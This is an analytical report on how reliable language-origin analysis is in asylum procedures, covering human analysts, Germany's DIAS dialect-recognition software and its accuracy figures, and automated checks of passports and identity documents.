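Speech often shows where a person comes from, so a report on it can help. The 2004 group accepts that the country of socialisation is often the country of origin. But a family can move abroad and keep its citizenship, as Farid's did when it took him to Mashhad. Matras describes a claimant who was born in Syria to an Egyptian mother and moved to Egypt as a small child. Verified would test whether this person is Syrian, even though the claimant should sound Egyptian if the story is true.

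Officials can confuse a person's linguistic community with their nationality even when the analyst has kept the two separate. Home Office guidance describes its supplier as grading how well speech fits a "linguistic community". But the same guidance gives model wording for discussing a favourable result with the claimant under a heading that describes the result as strong evidence of "the nationality or national origin claimed".

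In language testing, a test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result means what its users take it to mean. Two analysts could agree that Farid learned his Persian in Iran, but an official would still be wrong to treat this as proof of Iranian citizenship. The Australian team, which included the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, concluded that the reports their government used were neither valid nor reliable, and asked it to stop using them.

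An official can avoid the mistake by treating the report as evidence about childhood only, and settling citizenship by other means.

### Should a native speaker or a linguist do the listening?

The 2004 group wanted only qualified linguists to make these judgments, meaning people with current expertise in both linguistics and the particular language. It ruled out native speakers without training, comparing them to a fine tennis player who can't explain which muscles a stroke uses. It also told linguists to express their certainty in words such as "likely" and never as a percentage, since the method does not produce statistics of that kind. This is better than inventing a number, but the official still doesn't know how often a "likely" judgment turns out to be wrong.

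The main defenders of using native speakers are Tina Cambier-Langeveld, who has worked on language analysis for the Dutch immigration service, Jim Hoskin, who has written as an insider about Verified's methods, and the York phonetician Paul Foulkes. They argue partly on practical grounds that few of the languages that matter in asylum cases have complete and recent descriptions, and that linguists who grew up speaking them are rare. A linguist who relies on books will miss whatever the books leave out, while someone from the community may notice it at once. The agencies also screen the speakers they use. The Dutch service looks for people who have had long and continuing contact with the language area from an early age, then tests and trains them, and a linguist supervises their work.

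Supporters of pairing native speakers with linguists can also point to criminal cases. In *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*, Foulkes, French and Wilson (2019) class language analysis with phoneticians' descriptions of unknown speakers from recordings. Wilson reports how French and Foulkes's laboratory handled a one-hour recording of five men in Ghana who were allegedly discussing a drug shipment. The lawyers' transcript left out parts of the conversation. A Ghanaian linguist transcribed the passages in Twi, a local language in which fast speakers drop whole syllables, and the British team checked his work against the recording. The job took about 200 hours. In 2009 the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics endorsed this division of labour for asylum cases, with educated native speakers working under linguists.

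Critics reply that they never objected to native speakers as such. Peter Patrick, a linguist at Essex who signed the 2004 document, wrote that the question is how to use their knowledge, not whether to. Matras wants a linguist who knows the language to be in charge, and suspects that agencies avoid this because such people cost more. He quotes a consultant for Verified who wrote that an applicant's "melody dialect accent" proved him purely Egyptian. The consultant gave no examples, so nobody can check the judgment, even if it is right.

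Matras examined 50 of Verified's reports, from 2015 to 2017, on people who said they were Syrian. Half spoke Arabic and half Kurmanji. Fourteen people wrote the reports. None of them knew either language, and only one had specialised in phonetics. The alternative to Syria was always Egypt for the Arabic speakers and, with one exception, the dialect of northern Iraq and south-eastern Turkey for the Kurmanji speakers. In one report, the team listed 45 examples, marked 24 of them as consistent with the claimed origin, and concluded that the speech was "most likely inconsistent" with it. Matras himself argues that one rare form can outweigh twenty common ones, so the conclusion could still be correct. But the team did not say which examples it had given more weight, so the applicant had no way to challenge the result.

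These 50 reports can't show how often Verified was wrong, because they all went against the applicant and came from claims the Home Office had refused. Matras collected them through lawyers who were appealing. He knew the outcome of nine appeals, eight of which had succeeded. A successful appeal shows that the tribunal found the case good enough, but it doesn't prove that the person was Syrian.

Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes answered Matras in 2020, and Verified published extracts as *Language analysis still under strain*. Their main criticism is that he starts from the applicant's account and tests it alone, when an expert should always test it against a competing account. They also criticise the dialect recordings with which he compares applicants' speech: the Arabic speakers are bilingual, some were recorded in Britain, no place has more than two or three speakers, and the Kurmanji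 sample is unbalanced by sex, age and education. Matras concedes some of this, but points out that Verified's consultants are also bilingual and have lived in Western Europe for a decade or more, that one consultant usually represents a whole country, and that anyone can listen to his recordings.

Hoskin and colleagues are right that a rival explanation is needed. But a single fixed rival can also do harm, because a Palestinian compared only with Syrians and Egyptians may be wrongly identified as Egyptian. Matras's method checks each form against every Arabic dialect on record, so it considers more rivals than Verified did. Its weakness is that it relies on the life history the applicant gives. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Matras led a consultancy that wrote reports for refused applicants, while Hoskin and Cambier-Langeveld work inside the organisations he criticises.

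### How often are analysts right?

Sweden was the first to test whether language analysis correctly identifies where a person comes from. Its migration board and Eqvator, a company formed from the board's language section, looked at people whom Sweden had refused and returned to the country that the analysis indicated. They counted an analysis as correct if that country let the person in. They reported 78 successes out of 90 in 1996 and 40 out of 49 in 1998. A third round, in 1999, covered English speakers from eight African countries and found 40 successes out of 45. The success rates were between 82 and 89 percent, but border guards can admit foreigners by mistake or turn away citizens, and the agency was evaluating its own work.

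The Australian team studied 58 decisions of the country's Refugee Review Tribunal from 2000 to 2002. The language report contradicted the applicant in 48 of them, and the tribunal still recognised 35 of those 48 people as refugees. In 14 of the cases the applicant brought a second expert, and ten of them won. The team found that analysts had often relied on popular ideas about accents. Only two of the 58 reports appeared to use the phonetic alphabet, and in one case the analyst placed a man in Pakistan based on four words. Wilson reviewed that decision and found that the analyst had given further reasons, though mostly vague ones. The study shows that tribunal members often gave the reports little weight, but not whether the reports were right. Cambier-Langeveld has remarked that they might all have been correct or all wrong, and nobody knew where the 58 people came from.

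Wilson's own experiment, which she and Foulkes published in revised form in 2011, used speakers of known origin. Forty-two people listened online to seven recordings of English, five by Ghanaians and two by Nigerians, and rated how likely each speaker was to be using Ghanaian English. Some of the listeners were Ghanaians with no training in linguistics. The rest were British linguistics students, academic phoneticians and professional LADO analysts, who all got three pages of notes on Ghanaian pronunciation. Excluding "unsure" answers, the Ghanaians were right 86 percent of the time, the phoneticians 81 percent, the students 68 percent and the LADO analysts 55 percent, and listeners' confidence was not related to their accuracy.

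The professionals' result looks very poor, but none of them knew Ghanaian English, and they could not consult a native speaker as some would at work. The test also favored listeners inclined to say yes. Since five of the seven voices were Ghanaian, a listener who accepted all of them would have scored 71 percent. All the groups were more likely to accept a Nigerian as Ghanaian than to reject a Ghanaian. The Ghanaians and the phoneticians still scored above 71 percent, and they struggled with different voices. The Ghanaians misjudged one recording 44 percent of the time, against 10 percent for the phoneticians. On another recording, the Ghanaians were wrong 11 percent of the time and the phoneticians 40 percent. This is the best evidence for letting the two groups work together, although it comes from a few voices in one variety of English.

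Suppose a team of analysts correctly judged 86 percent of true claims and 86 percent of false ones, giving a likelihood ratio of about 6. In a group where 5 percent of claims are false, only about one in four of the claims the team contradicted would be false.

The Netherlands supplied real cases. In 2007 it granted an amnesty to a group of people whom it had earlier refused asylum, and some of them were then allowed to give their true identity without losing their status. The immigration service could check 124 old language analyses against the origin that came to light. In eight cases the applicant had also brought in a counter-expert. Cambier-Langeveld published the comparison in 2010:

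| Claimed origin | Origin established later | Dutch service | Counter-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Nigeria | Nigeria | Plausibly Sudan |
| Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone |
| Azerbaijan (Karabakh) | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to tell |
| Azerbaijan (Karabakh) | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to tell |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
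| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Possibly Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
| Saudi Arabia | Jordan | Iraq | Possibly Saudi Arabia |
| Azerbaijan (near Karabakh) | Armenia | Armenia | Karabakh area, hardly any doubt |

The Dutch teams, native speakers supervised by a linguist, rejected the false claim every time. They were less reliable in identifying where the person did come from, and in one case they were definite that it was Iraq when it was Jordan. Of the counter-experts, five supported a false claim, two could not tell, and one, the only native speaker among them, was right. At least one of the others had played a key part in writing the 2004 document. The linguist Helen Fraser, who also signed it, objected that some of these counter-experts may not have been suited to the task.

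Maaike Verrips, who ran a Dutch firm that supplied counter-reports, made a more serious objection. All eight claims were false, and the Dutch service had caught them all. But applicants order a counter-report only after an analysis has gone against them, so a false claim that the service had wrongly confirmed would never have entered this group. The eight cases are evidence against the counter-experts, but they can't be used to calculate the service's detection rate. They also can't be used to calculate how often the service wrongly disputes truthful claims, because none of the applicants was truthful.

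The 2004 group gave Armenian as its example of a language that crosses a border, yet the Dutch teams named the right country in all three Armenian cases. Native speakers may hear differences that linguists have not yet described. But a team that assigned every Armenian speaker to Armenia would also have got these three right, and would have wrongly contradicted every Armenian who really had fled Azerbaijan. Only recordings of people from both countries could show which explanation is correct.

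Known answers like these are rare. Sprakab alone wrote about 40,000 reports in its first ten years, whereas the Dutch amnesty allowed only 124 reports to be checked. Even those checks rely on what people said about themselves the second time. They had less reason to lie by then, but some may still have feared being sent back. Governments seldom follow up on the other reports. In *Asylum*, the minister Angela Eagle (2025) gave no figures when asked in Parliament how many people received asylum after the supplier had judged their claimed origin false.

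Experiments like Wilson's, with speakers of known origin, first need good descriptions of the dialects. For a later York thesis comparing supervised native speakers with linguists working alone, Muhammad (2021) began by describing the sounds of Nigerian speech. Wilson had also designed a larger test of the agencies' actual working methods and proposed it to five agencies, but it never took place because too few of the people she needed would cooperate.

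## How does Germany's dialect recognition software work, and how accurate is it?

By 2016, BAMF was commissioning 400 to 700 reports a year from human analysts, far too few for the number of people arriving without papers. In April 2017 it ordered the dialect software DIAS from a supplier with which it already had a contract. It tested the software in Bamberg until July, began a wider pilot in September and made it standard in all its offices in 2018. Most public information about DIAS comes from the federal government's written answers to opposition members of parliament. In an early answer, *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Bundesregierung, 2017), the government conceded that there were still no established scientific findings on automatic recognition of this kind.

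### One sample, from the telephone to the file

BAMF runs the test when a person lodges an asylum application. Under BAMF's internal instruction *Identitätsfeststellung* (2024), either a missing passport or doubts about an applicant's documents or statements can trigger it. The applicant must be at least 14 and must speak, or claim to speak, Arabic, Dari or Persian.

BAMF's *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), a tutorial for office staff, describes the procedure. A staff member enters the case number and a telephone extension, and the system calls back. The applicant then describes a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two to three minutes. When the staff member ends the recording, the result appears on screen with two quality checks, which measure how much speech the recording contains and how clearly it stands out from the noise. If a check fails, a warning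 appears and the staff member should repeat the recording. Otherwise, the staff member can send the report to the applicant's file with one click.

Staff see the result before they decide whether to repeat the recording, because the repeat button is on the same page as the percentages. Those who expected a different result may be quicker to blame the telephone line. BAMF could prevent this by hiding the result until the recording has passed the quality checks.

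The software's report gives a percentage for each dialect and some details of the recording. Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) gives the example of 85 percent Gulf, 10 percent Levantine (the Arabic of Syria and its western neighbours) and 5 percent Maghrebi (the Arabic of north-west Africa). The report doesn't list the sounds or words behind these numbers. A human analyst's report lists them, so an applicant can explain, for example, that they learned a certain word from a flatmate. Farid has only the percentages to respond to, so he can only tell the interviewer that he went to school in Mashhad.

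In the interview, the official must raise any contradiction. Before or after the interview, the official ticks one of two boxes in the file, "report supports applicant's statements" or "report does not support applicant's statements". There is no box for an unclear result, so an official who gets 45 percent Levantine and 40 percent Iraqi still has to choose one.

If serious doubts remain after the interview, BAMF can commission a human analyst, who works from a new recording of about 30 minutes. The instruction reserves this for exceptional cases, such as criminal offenders, people in detention and cases where a court has ordered it. BAMF's *Anfrage nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2022), a reply to a freedom of information request, confirms that no linguist or native speaker checks DIAS results. Most applicants whom the software contradicts therefore never get a second opinion on their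 speech. This matters because in 2017 analysts confirmed the origin that the official suspected in only 160 of 292 reports.

### How software turns a voice into percentages

According to Verfassungsblog, DIAS uses i-vectors, phoneme statistics and syntax analysis. BAMF keeps the details internal, but i-vectors and phoneme statistics are standard methods in speech technology.

An i-vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that summarises how a recording sounds. Software usually computes it in four steps:

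1. It cuts the recording into overlapping slices of about a fortieth of a second. A few dozen numbers describe each slice by recording how strong the sound is at different frequencies. Two minutes of speech give roughly 12,000 slices.
2. It compares the slices with a general model of speech that developers have built from many speakers. The model contains perhaps a thousand typical sounds, with average values for each.
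3. For each typical sound, it works out how far this speaker's version differs from the average. One speaker's long *a* may, for instance, be consistently closer to an *e*. This gives tens of thousands of differences.
4. Many of these differences go together, so the software can describe them all with a much shorter list of numbers. This list is the i-vector.

The formula is M = m + Tw, where M is the list of this speaker's averages, m is the same list for speech in general, and w is the i-vector. T is a table that the developers compute from earlier recordings, showing which differences from the general averages tend to occur together. The software compares w with the i-vectors of known speakers of each dialect and scores how well it fits each group.

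The speaker's age and sex, background noise and the telephone line also change how a recording sounds, and therefore its i-vector. Developers try to filter out these influences, but can only do so for conditions that occur in their training recordings.

A phoneme is a sound that distinguishes one word from another, such as *b* or *p* in English. Software computes phoneme statistics by converting the recording into a string of phonemes and counting how often each one occurs and how often particular phonemes follow each other. It then compares these counts with those typical of each dialect. For example, many hard *g* sounds and few *j* sounds would suggest an Egyptian dialect. A two-minute recording contains enough speech to count common sounds, but a distinctive word such as *mu* or *miš* may occur once or not at all. Human analysts can ask a question that prompts the speaker to use the word.

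In 2017 the government told parliament that DIAS did not use machine learning. This is doubtful, because BAMF itself describes training the dialect models on recordings, which is machine learning in the ordinary sense.

### What the software learned from

The Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (August 2022) lists the sources of the training data. Most recordings came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a supplier of language data at the University of Pennsylvania. A few came from the company Clickworker, and BAMF added its own anonymised samples for Arabic. Vallorani is therefore wrong to say that Germany has disclosed the origin of only the Levantine data.

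Levantine Arabic had 6,680 recordings, while the other four Arabic groups (Egyptian, Maghrebi, Gulf and Iraqi) had between 1,158 and 1,968 each. Persian had 1,759 and Dari only 614. Pashto, the other main language of Afghanistan, had 5,404.

The software also has models for 19 other languages, including Turkish, Russian and Chinese, which help it recognise speech that belongs to none of its target groups. The report then shows "other language" or "other dialect", so DIAS is better than software that must always choose from its list. But none of the 19 is Kurdish, which many Syrians and Iraqis speak. The government was considering a Kurdish model in 2017 and was still planning one in 2022.

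BAMF added Persian, Dari and Pashto to the software in July 2022. Mark Liberman, who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, told AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, that drawing clear lines between the three was "probably pretty much hopeless". He added that he is no expert on Persian languages (*The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*). His doubt is more convincing for Persian and Dari, which are varieties of one language, than for Pashto, which Persian speakers cannot understand without learning it. However, BAMF dropped Pashto in April 2023.

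The government has not said how old the recordings are. According to Verfassungsblog, linguists last checked the quality of the training data in 2023, and BAMF has bought no new data from outside. Speech changes over time, especially in places that many people have fled, so a young applicant may speak differently from everyone in the recordings.

### What the official figures count

The government has published recognition rates, support rates and the number of tests that BAMF ran. The recognition rate comes from tests on recordings whose dialect BAMF believes it knows. The support rate is the share of real cases in which the official ticked "supports".

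| Period | Tests run | Reports supporting the applicant | Recognition rate for Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | 79% | about 80% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | 78% | about 85%, after retraining |
| 2022 | 29,632 | 78% | about 85% |
| January to June 2023 | 22,947 | 81% | about 87%, after retraining |
| January to June 2024 | 2,431 | 91% | no figure |

The 2023 figures and the 2022 total come from the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, an answer of November 2023. The government gave 2022 recognition rates of 73.07 percent for Persian and Dari together and 77.7 percent for Pashto. The 75 percent that Manzotti reports for the non-Arabic languages appears to be a rounded average of the two. According to Verfassungsblog, BAMF now claims a rate of "up to 85%", lower than the 87 percent of 2023, and has not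 explained the difference.

Members of parliament asked in 2022 for error rates by dialect but got one figure for all five Arabic dialect groups. The government has also not said how many recordings the tests contained, who the speakers were, or whether they spoke over an office telephone.

The support rate does not measure accuracy, since a program that agreed with every applicant would score 100 percent. Riemer and colleagues nonetheless describe its rise to 91 percent in 2024 as an improvement in accuracy. The government also warns that these numbers are not very reliable because officials enter them by hand.

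The 91 percent figure also comes from a much smaller group, because tests fell by 89 percent between early 2023 and early 2024, far more than asylum applications did. BAMF may have been testing a different kind of applicant by then, or counting differently.

Cost is one point in the software's favour. BAMF spent about €4 million on it between 2017 and summer 2022. Each test cost about €55 in 2021, while the Home Office was paying roughly £250 for a human report some years earlier. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) calls BAMF's digital tools expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful. "Expensive" seems unfair to DIAS, unless its results are too unreliable to justify even €55 per test.

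### Does the software have an error rate?

In December 2017, the government put the error rate of DIAS at about 20 percent. Since 2022, it has answered the same question by saying that there is no error rate, because a result is only an indication of origin and has no evidential value.

If DIAS reports Gulf Arabic for someone who speaks Levantine Arabic, the report is wrong, however little weight the official gives it. A recognition rate of 87 percent means that the software assigned 13 percent of the test recordings to the wrong group. BAMF's instruction describes DIAS as helping to verify or falsify the country of origin, but the government told parliament that a result can neither confirm nor refute it.

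A better argument for caution is that the 13 percent applies to test recordings. BAMF doesn't know how often DIAS is wrong about real applicants, because it usually can't be sure where they come from. But the government mentioned in its answer of August 2022 that its case numbers shift when applicants hand in passports after the test. BAMF could take everyone whose passport proved genuine and confirmed the claimed nationality, and count how often DIAS had contradicted them. People who manage to obtain a passport are not typical of all applicants, and may come more often from cities, but this would give a direct estimate of the false alarm rate at almost no cost.

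BAMF could also compare DIAS with its human analysts in the cases where it used both. In 2017 the government said that it had not collected this information.

Outside researchers have little information about DIAS. In 2022, BAMF refused to release its data protection assessment for DIAS, arguing that applicants could learn how the software works and practise the right sounds and grammar. That worry is reasonable for technical details, but publishing error rates by dialect would not teach applicants to imitate one.

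In 2017, the government expected results from an evaluation of the software in the second quarter of 2018 and planned to involve scientists that year. In July 2022, BAMF said an evaluation was still planned. The technical university TH Nürnberg carried one out in 2024. According to Verfassungsblog, the results were still unpublished in June 2026, and it was unclear when they would be released.

### A worked example for early 2023

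In the first half of 2023, 81 percent of reports supported the applicant and 19 percent did not. How many of the contradicted applicants were telling the truth? The answer requires assumptions:

- The recognition rate of 87 percent also holds in use, so 87 percent of truthful applicants get a supporting report.
- Only 5 percent of people with false claims get a supporting report.
- Officials ticked the box that matched the report.

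Let t be the share of claims that are true. The supporting reports come from truthful applicants whom DIAS got right and from the few false claimants whom it missed, so:

0.87 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t) = 0.81

The share of true claims, t, is therefore 0.76 / 0.82, or about 93 percent. In a group of 10,000 applicants, 9,268 claims would be true and 732 false. DIAS results would contradict 1,205 of the true claims and 695 of the false ones, so about 63 percent of the contradicted claims would be true.

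The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If only 81 percent of truthful applicants got a supporting report, the equation would give t = 1. Every claim would be true and every contradiction would be an error. The table repeats the calculation for other values, and its last column assumes that half of the people with false claims get a supporting report:

| Truthful applicants whom reports support | Claims that are true | Truthful people among those contradicted | The same, if half of false claims get support |
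|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 84% | 96% | 81% | 77% |
| 87% | 93% | 63% | 57% |
| 90% | 89% | 47% | 41% |
| 95% | 84% | 22% | 18% |

For many false claims, a miss rate of 50 percent is more realistic than 5 percent. The software's dialect groups are large, so a Lebanese or Jordanian who claims to be Syrian will probably get a Levantine result that supports the claim. As the table shows, the higher miss rate only slightly changes the share of truthful people among those contradicted. It matters more to the authorities, who will miss more false claims.

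The 87 percent recognition rate is more doubtful, because it comes from tests on Arabic alone, and the tests in early 2023 also included speakers of Persian, Dari and, until April, Pashto. The government has not said how many of these speakers were tested, but there may have been many. BAMF added the languages in July 2022, and the number of tests rose from 7,808 in the first half of that year to 21,824 in the second, if the two counts are comparable. If 43 percent of the tests in early 2023 had been in languages with a recognition rate of 73 percent, the average would have been 81 percent, and errors alone could explain every contradiction.

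The rate may also have been higher than 87 percent. In early 2024, 91 percent of reports supported the applicant. That overall figure would be impossible if the software supported only 87 percent of truthful applicants and even fewer of the others. Either the software did better on the people tested in 2024 than its 2023 test suggests, or officials ticked "supports" for some reports that did not quite match the claim, perhaps after hearing an explanation in the interview. The recognition rate is therefore a poor guide to results in use, which could be higher or lower.

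For Farid, the relevant figure is the software's 73 percent accuracy for Persian and Dari. Suppose it mistakes Dari for Iranian Persian 27 percent of the time, and Iranian Persian for Dari equally often. A result of Iranian Persian then has a likelihood ratio of 73 to 27, or about 2.7. If 5 percent of people who claim to be Afghan are really Iranian, this result raises the probability that Farid is Iranian to about 12 percent. If 30 percent are, the probability rises to about 54 percent. Both figures are too high for Farid because he grew up in Mashhad, where an Afghan could have learned to speak Iranian Persian.

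### The figures by nationality

The answer of August 2022 also breaks the support rate down by nationality, and the differences are large:

| Nationality | Supported in 2021 | Supported, January to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Algeria | 92.3% | 95.8% |
| Iraq | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| Syria | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| Egypt | 66.7% | 59.4% |
| Sudan | 53.8% | 29.4% |
| Yemen | 91.3% | 27.8% |

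Germany rejects most Moroccan claims, so few people have a reason to pretend to be Moroccan. Nearly all the cases in which DIAS contradicts a claim to be Moroccan are therefore probably false alarms, which puts the false alarm rate for Moroccans at 3 to 5 percent. This is the best evidence that DIAS works well for at least one group. Maghrebi Arabic is very different from the other varieties, which makes it easier to recognise.

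By contrast, the rate for Yemen fell from 91.3 to 27.8 percent within about a year, with each rate based on at most a few hundred people. If the software had supported 85 percent of truthful Yemenis and 5 percent of the others throughout, more than 70 percent of claims in early 2022 would have been false. In 2021, more than 100 percent would have been true, which is impossible. So either the software's performance for Yemenis changed sharply, or officials changed what they counted as support. The government gave no explanation. None of the five Arabic groups is Yemeni or Sudanese, so an official has to decide whether, say, a Gulf result fits a person from Yemen.

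The results for Syrians matter most because Syrians made up half of all tests, and in early 2022 they received roughly six in ten of the contradictory reports. Some of those reports were surely right, since Syrians had good prospects of protection, which gave other people a reason to pose as them. But many people in eastern Syria speak dialects close to Iraqi Arabic, so DIAS could recognise their dialect correctly and the official could still tick "does not support".

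The official needs a table showing how often DIAS assigns speakers of each dialect to each of the others. A strong Maghrebi result could be important evidence against an applicant's claim to be from Damascus if the software rarely classifies Damascus speakers as Maghrebi, but an Iraqi result for someone from eastern Syria is weak evidence. BAMF could presumably produce this table from its own tests, but it has not published one.

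### Do research results suggest a lower figure?

The members of parliament who questioned the government in 2017 cited a 2016 paper by Ahmed Ali and colleagues on Arabic broadcast speech. It reported about 60 percent accuracy, using i-vectors together with information about sounds and words. BAMF's figure at the time was 80 percent. The higher figure is possible, because BAMF's recordings may have been longer than broadcast clips and more like the training data, but nobody can check this without a description of the test.

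Researchers now mostly use neural networks trained on very large speech collections, but in June 2026 Verfassungsblog still listed i-vectors, an older technique, among those DIAS uses. The newer methods do poorly on recordings unlike their training data, and the best team in the 2026 Arabic competition misidentified more than 40 percent of such recordings. DIAS would probably do better, because it distinguishes only five Arabic dialect groups and the teams had to choose among more dialects. But BAMF has published no test of DIAS on recordings unlike its training data, so outsiders cannot tell how far its 87 percent accuracy would fall.

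BAMF has an advantage over its competitors because it trains its Arabic models partly on its own samples, which presumably sound like its future recordings because speakers use the same telephones and describe the same picture. This probably explains part of the rise in accuracy from 80 to 85 percent in 2021. It helps only if the samples are labeled correctly, though, and BAMF often doesn't know for certain where the speakers came from. Verfassungsblog reports that trained linguists label the training data. They would have the same difficulties with mixed speech and border regions as the human analysts. If BAMF tested the software on samples with the same kind of labels, the linguists' mistakes would count as correct answers. A speaker who mixes two dialects may also fit none of the software's groups, however much data BAMF adds.

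### The plan for a shared European tool

Germany has promoted DIAS abroad. BAMF demonstrated it in Norway and Switzerland, and ran a pilot project on exchanging speech recordings with eight countries, including Austria, Sweden and the Netherlands. According to the German government, the project was meant to test the legal and technical side of helping each other with language analysis, not to collect training data. BAMF did not let the other countries use DIAS.

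Manzotti describes a plan for shared language analysis that the EUAA announced in a 2023 strategy on digital technology. The agency would first coordinate the countries involved and develop common standards and procedures. Once lawmakers have adjusted its mandate, it would set up language recognition software as a first check and a pool of human analysts as a second. The agency expects lower costs, smaller differences between national authorities, and faster and better decisions. Seven EU states and Switzerland already used some form of language analysis in 2022, and six more states were considering it.

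The plan sensibly puts standards before software, but the strategy already describes the German system as "providing fast and reliable assessment" of origin. Manzotti expects the European tool to rely largely on DIAS. If it does, the EUAA will need better evidence than the German government has published, starting with the Nuremberg evaluation.

The second check may also come too late. Border screening in the EU must end within seven days, and screening inside a country within three. Manzotti therefore expects the analysts to become involved only during the asylum procedure, by which time the software could already have influenced the nationality on the screening form. The applicant can have an objection noted on the form, but the authorities don't have to look into it at that stage.

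A shared tool would make proper testing cheaper, because countries could pool recordings of people whose origin they have since confirmed. It would also spread mistakes from one country to another. At present, someone whom DIAS misclassifies in Germany could still be assessed by a human analyst in the Netherlands. If both countries used the same software, the second result would probably repeat the first, and officials might mistake it for independent confirmation.

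## How reliable are automated checks of documents and faces?

BAMF can check DIAS results against passports that applicants hand in later only if it can tell genuine passports from forged ones. One kind of document check is nearly impossible to fool, and face matching has become very accurate for some tasks. But products perform very differently in published tests, and even a correct result may prove less than an official thinks.

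### Three questions about a document

A check on a passport or identity card can help with three separate questions:

- Did the state named on the document issue it?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- Does it belong to the person who handed it in?

A document can pass one check and fail another. According to *Den Ausweis bitte mal*, an article in fluter, a magazine from Germany's civic education agency, one method that works is to steal a passport and change the photograph, name and number. The state issued that passport, but someone has altered it. If the thief instead sells it unaltered to a person who resembles the owner, only checking whether the passport belongs to the person presenting it will reveal the fraud.

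No document check can show whether an applicant needs protection. A genuine passport may establish which country the official has to consider, but not what happened to the holder there.

### Chips and digital signatures

Many modern passports contain a chip with the holder's name, date of birth and photograph. A reader checks the chip in four steps:

1. It copies the data from the chip.
2. It computes a hash of each part. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone changes a single letter of the data. The reader compares these hashes with a list stored on the chip.
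3. It checks the digital signature on that list, using a public key. Only someone with the matching secret key, which the issuing authority holds, could have produced the signature.
4. It checks that the public key really belongs to the issuing authority, using a certificate from the country itself.

If every step succeeds, the data came from the issuing state and nobody has changed them. A forger can still copy the chip's readable data, including the signature, onto a different chip. Many passports therefore hold another secret key that never leaves the chip. The passport reader sends a random number, and the chip must return an answer that only this key can produce.

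The method doesn't work on documents without a chip. It also fails if the chip is broken or the reader lacks the country's certificate, and the office then knows no more about the document than before. A valid signature shows only that the data is what the state's own staff entered, so a passport passes all four steps even if a bribed clerk entered a false name.

In Germany, 65.4 percent of first-time asylum applicants in 2025 had no passport, passport substitute or identity card to check, according to figures the government gave the Bundestag. The share was 97.9 percent for Guineans, 91.3 percent for Somalis and 63.5 percent for Afghans, but only 10.8 percent for Venezuelans. The total appears to include 17,707 babies born in Germany, so the share among adults may be lower.

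### Light, specimens and worn paper

For other documents, examiners look at the material. Ordinary office paper glows under ultraviolet light because manufacturers add brighteners, while security paper stays dark except for its fluorescent threads and patterns. Some inks disappear under infrared light. A machine can photograph a page under each kind of light and compare the pictures with those of a genuine document of the same type and year.

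Software can also check the two lines of characters at the foot of a passport's data page. Some of the digits there are check digits, which the issuing office computes from the others by multiplying them in turn by 7, 3 and 1, adding the products and keeping the last digit of the sum. A wrong check digit is a reason to look closer, but the formula is public, so correct ones do little to prove that a passport is genuine.

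The comparison needs a specimen, and for many documents no reliable one exists. A retired detective who examined papers for BAMF told fluter that Indian driving licences were "hell" because they exist in every possible variation, and some look like cardboard stamped with a carved potato. Farid's father has an older Afghan identity paper, filled in by hand at a local office in Herat. An examiner would need specimens from that office and those years to tell signs of forgery from a clerk's habits. Water damage and wear can also hide the features an examiner would compare with a specimen.

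Software that checks documents needs to be able to report "cannot assess". If it must choose between genuine and forged, it will tend to call unusual papers forged, which will mostly harm applicants from countries with poor registries.

BAMF relies largely on human examiners to check documents. The government told the Bundestag that BAMF began checking them in stages in 2017. Trained staff first look at papers from the more common countries. They pass suspicious ones to centres in Leipzig, Bamberg and Berlin, which send only the most suspicious, about 9 percent of all documents, to the forensic unit at headquarters. An internal instruction on the website FragDenStaat requires a forensic check of every document suitable as proof of identity, even if an embassy has already examined the passport for a visa.

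When BAMF finds that a document is forged, it sends a report to the state's criminal police, according to its *Procedure involved in examining documents*. If an examiner mistakes a genuine document for a forgery, the applicant may face a criminal investigation as well as a weaker asylum claim.

### Software that learns to spot forgeries

Developers also train neural networks on pictures of genuine and forged documents. A network learns differences that nobody listed in advance, such as a slight change in texture around a replaced photograph. It can work without a specimen of the exact document, but it may miss a forgery made by a method absent from its training pictures.

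*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a research survey, explains how testers measure systems that detect forged documents. Under an international standard, they report the share of forgeries the system accepts and the share of genuine documents it rejects. Many studies give only the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where these two shares are equal. Others give the share of genuine documents rejected when the system accepts 10, 5 or 1 percent of forgeries.

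These measures suit a bank, which may first decide how much fraud to accept and then measure how many genuine customers the software rejects. An asylum office should first limit how many genuine documents the software may reject, to one in 200, say, and then measure how many forgeries it still catches. The survey also found no common framework for testing both physical forgeries held up to a camera and digital manipulation. For physical forgeries, there is no standard measure of whether the system marks the right place on the document. An applicant needs to know that place to explain a tear or stain.

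Forgers can now use image generators. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested several publicly available models, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen, Flux and Nano-Banana. The models reproduced the surface look of a document but not its structural and forensic features. Later models may do better, but a generated picture still has no ultraviolet thread or signed chip. The risk is greatest where an authority accepts photographs or scans instead of the original, because an examiner can't check a scan for either feature.

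### What the American trials found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most informative public tests of commercial document software. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in the first trial, testers photographed 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake American identity cards with several kinds of smartphone and ran the pictures through 12 systems. Performance varied by issuing state and by phone. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10 percent but did not publish the detailed results.

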